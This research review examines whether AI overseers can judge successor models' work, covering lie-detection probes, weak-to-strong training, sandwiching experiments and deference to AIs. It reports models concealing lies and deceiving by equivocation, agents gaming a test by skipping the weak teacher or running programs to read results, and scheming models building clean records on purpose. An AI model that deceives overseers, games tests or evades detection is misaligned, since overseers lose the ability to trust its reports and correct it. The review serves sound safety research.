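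Trying harder to hide a lie doesn't necessarily help a model avoid detection. In *Rift* (2026), researchers told models to invent a lie and make it sound so natural that the user would never suspect. A measure of the models' internal activity still separated every lie from its truthful counterpart. The measure was even higher for the concealed lies, but that may be because the instructions to conceal were longer, and the measure can rise with the length of the text. The experiment didn't test models trained against the detector, which is the case Christiano's argument is about.

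Probes seem to work better on what a model says than on what it does. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried probes on Phi-4's games of Among Us. The AUROC was 0.98 when the probe read only the model's spoken statements, and 0.65 when it read all of the model's actions, most of which involved no speech. It was 0.95 when the probe could also read the model's reasoning. They warn that the probe may partly have been recognising the model's role in the game. Asking an agent about its actions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, is a sensible way to address this weakness because it gives the probe a statement to read.

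However, a model can mislead people without saying anything false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't claim to detect that. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study of Among Us in which models deceived one another mostly by equivocating, with few outright lies. A successor could likewise fill its reports with true statements that leave the wrong impression. A lie-detection probe also won't flag a false statement that the successor believes.

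## Whether an overseer can judge work in fields it does not know

An overseer that doesn't know a field may also miss its successor's honest mistakes. How much this matters depends on what the overseer can do with the work.

### Testing the result, following the argument, or neither

Here are examples of three situations an overseer might be in:

- It can test the result. If the successor claims to have made a program twice as fast, the overseer can run the program and time it.
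- It can't test the result but can follow the argument. If the successor explains why a server failed last week, the overseer can check each step of the explanation against the logs.
- It can do neither. The successor might argue that a new training method will keep much stronger models honest. Those models don't exist yet, and the argument may use ideas the overseer has never met.

When the overseer can test the result, the gap between the two models hardly matters, because a test such as timing works equally well whichever model runs it. A small gap helps a lot when the overseer has to follow an argument, because it already knows most of what it needs and can work out the rest by taking longer or splitting the argument into parts.

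A small overall gap helps least when the overseer can neither test the work nor follow it, because the overseer then needs to know the field. Overall scores such as the ECI can't show whether it does, because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can mark. Two models three points apart on the index could differ much more in a field where nobody can mark the answers.

Suppose a successor submits 100 pieces of work, of which 80 are sound. An overseer with a good test approves all 80 and rejects 18 of the 20 flawed ones, so about 98% of what it approves is sound. An overseer that can only guess approves half of the sound pieces and half of the flawed ones, so 80% of what it approves is sound, the same as if it had approved everything.

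Carlsmith sorts research in a similar way. In "number go up" research, a score measures progress. In normal science, people have to interpret their experiments, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, because disagreements in it are so widespread and persistent. Following an argument is therefore not always enough to judge it, since philosophers often follow each other's arguments and still disagree.

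Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is close to normal science. But he thinks a safety case, the argument that an AI is safe enough to rely on, is at least partly conceptual. The decision to promote a successor depends on such an argument, even if all the experiments behind it are easy to check.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

An overseer that can't judge a successor's work may still be able to train it to do the work well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training strong models on the answers of weaker ones. For each task, they did the following:

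1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This became the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor answered new questions, making some mistakes, and they trained a larger model on its answers.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. They called this score the strong ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

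PGR = (result − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong ceiling is 90%, and the larger model scores 78% after training on the supervisor's answers, the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the larger model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers.

The larger model can outperform its supervisor because it may already know how to do the task from its earlier training. The supervisor only has to show it which task to do. This is encouraging for unfamiliar fields, because the overseer doesn't need the skill itself.

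Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in pretraining compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. They tried 22 sets of language questions, a collection of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer. With plain training on the supervisor's answers, the results were very different:

| Task | Gap recovered | As the larger model grows | Effect of intermediate models |
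|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest models | Recovery rises | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Recovery falls | Clear improvement |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | No improvement |

The best evidence here for a chain of overseers comes from chess. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the largest model, and had each model train the next. This recovered more of the gap than having the supervisor train the largest model directly, especially when the largest model was much larger than the supervisor.

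Reward modelling is the closest of the three to an overseer's job, because it involves judging other models' answers. Even small gaps gave poor results there, and using intermediate models brought no benefit in preliminary experiments. This is a bad sign for the small-gap premise, although the models are now old and Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept.

One method did improve the results on language questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that it turns the larger model's own predictions into firm answers and reinforces the model's confidence in them. With the weakest supervisor and the largest model, the median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method works by letting the successor overrule the overseer, which is fine if the successor is honest and merely better informed, but makes the method uncomfortable for an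 overseer to depend on.

A successor only slightly stronger than its overseer might also inherit more of its errors, since larger models copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse with future systems. A superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which makes it easier to learn to imitate their judgements, mistakes included. Superhuman skills may also be harder to bring out. Today's models learned from a great deal of text by people who were already good at the tasks used in the tests, but no such examples exist for superhuman skills.

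### What later studies add

Some newer evidence favours small steps. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion parameters. But the size of the stronger model also mattered. A 3-billion-parameter supervisor improved a 7-billion-parameter model more than a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor improved a 3-billion-parameter one, even though the first pair had a slightly larger size ratio.

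*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the method, which come mainly from the weak model and the training objective. The weak model, which acts as the supervisor, has to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. An overseer in an unfamiliar field may well fail at both.

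Having the overseer give more feedback may not help either. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a strong model trained only to match its supervisor's answers should imitate the supervisor perfectly, which would mean a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more of the teacher's answers eventually removed the benefit, even when the student had much greater capacity. So a developer who runs a thousand copies of an overseer to produce more training labels could make the successor worse.

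### Agents that improved the method

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents find better methods of weak-to-strong training. The strong model was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and its teacher was an older Qwen model with 0.5 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

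The improvement is impressive, even though the agents worked many more hours than the people did. If a weak teacher can bring out nearly everything a strong model knows, an overseer's ignorance of a field matters much less.

However, the agents were doing work that people could test. A server scored each of their ideas using questions with known answers, so the agents could keep trying things until the score went up. A developer whose overseer works in a field without known answers can't calculate a PGR, because measuring both the result and the strong ceiling requires those answers. The developer would have to find a method in a field that has known answers and hope that it also works in the overseer's field.

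To test that hope, Anthropic took the agents' two best methods, developed on chat tasks, and tried them on maths and coding. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the system it uses to train its commercial models, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one idea there, with a simple way of scoring, so the failure may reflect the trial more than the method. But Anthropic also says the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

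The agents also tried to game the test. On the maths tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, where the strong model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, an agent realised it could run the program and read the result. Anthropic was able to catch and disqualify these entries because people still understood what the agents had done.

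Anthropic worries that this may not last. Over time, AIs doing research could produce what it calls an "alien science", whose ideas and results people find very hard to verify. When a test has known answers, people can see that a method works on it without understanding the method. But they need to understand the method to tell whether it works by cheating and whether it is likely to work on a different model. Such tests are also hard to find in alignment. In its account of the August follow-up study, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

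### People who know less than the model

Sandwiching experiments put people in the position of an overseer that doesn't know the field. A commenter cited one such experiment as evidence that an aligned model could reliably produce an aligned successor.

In 2022, Anthropic gave people two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects. The others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to deal with. They could talk to a chatbot that they knew was unreliable. The average scores were:

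| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment was small and made the task easier for people in some important ways. Each set of results comes from four people answering 100 questions. Anthropic had removed a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help, since the experiment was about people who lacked the necessary skills. Unlike an overseer in an unfamiliar field, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the chatbot worked.

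The chatbot also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Anthropic reports that participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible claims that were false, and it didn't consider the method good enough for high-stakes use.

*Confirmation bias*, a later paper by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the success. People may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses among four choices on the others would score 55% alone. If the chatbot is right 65% of the time, including on the questions the person doesn't know, accepting its answers to those questions raises the score to 79%. That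 is better than either would score alone, but the person hasn't judged any of the chatbot's answers.

In support of this, the reanalysis found that people were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. This isn't conclusive, because people probably had longer conversations about harder questions. But if the explanation is even partly right, the benefit will shrink as models learn more of what their overseers know. When the successor knows everything its overseer knows, this strategy amounts to accepting all of the successor's answers.

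Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. In both, the model's answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy was 55% before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

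Showing people the model's arguments for both sides didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong, which gives some support to debate. People who rejected a wrong answer had often caught the model contradicting itself, a method that wouldn't work on a model whose false beliefs were consistent.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing GPT-4's answer. Those who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they took every true detail they found as evidence for the whole answer. Ten people who never saw the model's answers scored 73% from web searches alone, and two of them did better than any of the 106 who had.

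These were people, and an AI overseer would have more patience and would know more to begin with. But Recchia and colleagues cite research that found confirmation bias in language models too, and other work showing that models often fail to find the error in a subtly incorrect program even when they can write a correct one. The second finding weakens the common argument that checking work is easier than doing it.

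They also offer a different explanation for the encouraging finding by Engels and colleagues that stronger judges did better in debate. The questions stayed equally hard, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers. If so, the results don't show that stronger judges would be better at assessing arguments about something they don't know.

### Judging the process instead of the output

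If an overseer can't judge a piece of work directly, it can consider where the work came from. Carlsmith calls these two approaches output-focused and process-focused evaluation. Suppose some professors have written a textbook on string theory. A physicist can read it and look for mistakes. Someone who knows no physics can still ask who the professors are, how reliable their earlier work was and whether they were trying to get it right.

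People judge human researchers in both ways. Carlsmith thinks evidence about process may be harder to get for AI, because a human colleague is usually doing their best, while a model may be cheating or telling its reader what they want to hear. He suggests two main sources of evidence. Developers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't, and they can examine the model's internal workings.

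If a successor completes 300 checkable tasks without an error, its overseer can be about 95% confident that the successor's error rate on similar tasks is below 1%. To trust the successor's work in another field, the overseer needs a reason to think that the record carries over, and an uneven capability profile is a reason to doubt that it does. A scheming model could also build up a perfect record on purpose, which is why Carlsmith puts so much emphasis on detecting and preventing scheming.

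Carlsmith thinks developers should start by automating the kinds of alignment research they can test. They could then use an enormous amount of that research to learn which oversight methods work, and apply those methods to conceptual questions. This is a good answer to part of Gao's argument that models will learn to build successors before they learn to align them. It depends on testable research being enough to get started, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it is. He also expects companies to work on the problem for their own reasons, because business strategies and new approaches to curing cancer are hard to evaluate too. He worries that their solutions may arrive too late in a period of very rapid progress.

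Process-focused evaluation could suit a chain of overseers well, because an overseer that helped train its successor knows a lot about how it was developed. The overseer also doesn't need to know every field the successor works in, so long as the successor's good behaviour carries over between fields.

### What AIs need before people defer to them

People may eventually have to let AI systems answer important questions without being able to check the answers. Ryan Greenblatt considers what this would take in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He defines full deference as letting AIs do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. He mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem and asks what else could go wrong.

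The AIs would need to be good at more than general reasoning and AI research. Greenblatt's list includes:

- working on messy conceptual problems
- anticipating safety problems
- making strategic decisions when there is little feedback
- forming accurate beliefs in fields where nobody can tell them whether they are right.

He suggests that a reasonable target is for the AIs to match the best human experts in safety research. The AIs would also have to apply these abilities faithfully to tasks very different from any that people could check in training, and keep doing so through the equivalent of decades of work.

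Greenblatt hopes the first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect, because each generation would make the next wiser and better aligned, in something like the basin of instruction following. Given a good start, he thinks such AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over outside threats, though he puts a question mark after the figure. He also says it is unclear how easy it would be to get a good start.

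Greenblatt recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than deference requires. Less capable AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, and they would already work much faster than people. The plan again assumes that no essential skill lags far behind the others, but efficient learning might. Conceptual fields have little data to learn from, so an AI might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI with that ability, trained on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, could become vastly superhuman in every field where data is plentiful. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident, and he has no particular solution if it does.

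He also worries less than many people do about disagreement among safety researchers. He names four who disagree a great deal, including Nate Soares, and thinks AIs with judgement about as good as any of theirs would probably be good enough. Poor judgement within that range might make the work several times slower, but empirical evidence could settle many of the disagreements.

Developers would still have to test whether an AI had reached this standard. They could check its judgement on questions with withheld answers, or work out what a way of reasoning would have predicted at some past date. But they would have to use the results to predict how the AI will behave on tasks they can't check, and on a scale they can't try even once. Some of the tasks, such as building a smarter AI, are too dangerous to use as tests. Greenblatt expects testing to be good enough to help developers improve their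 methods, but not to provide a high level of assurance.
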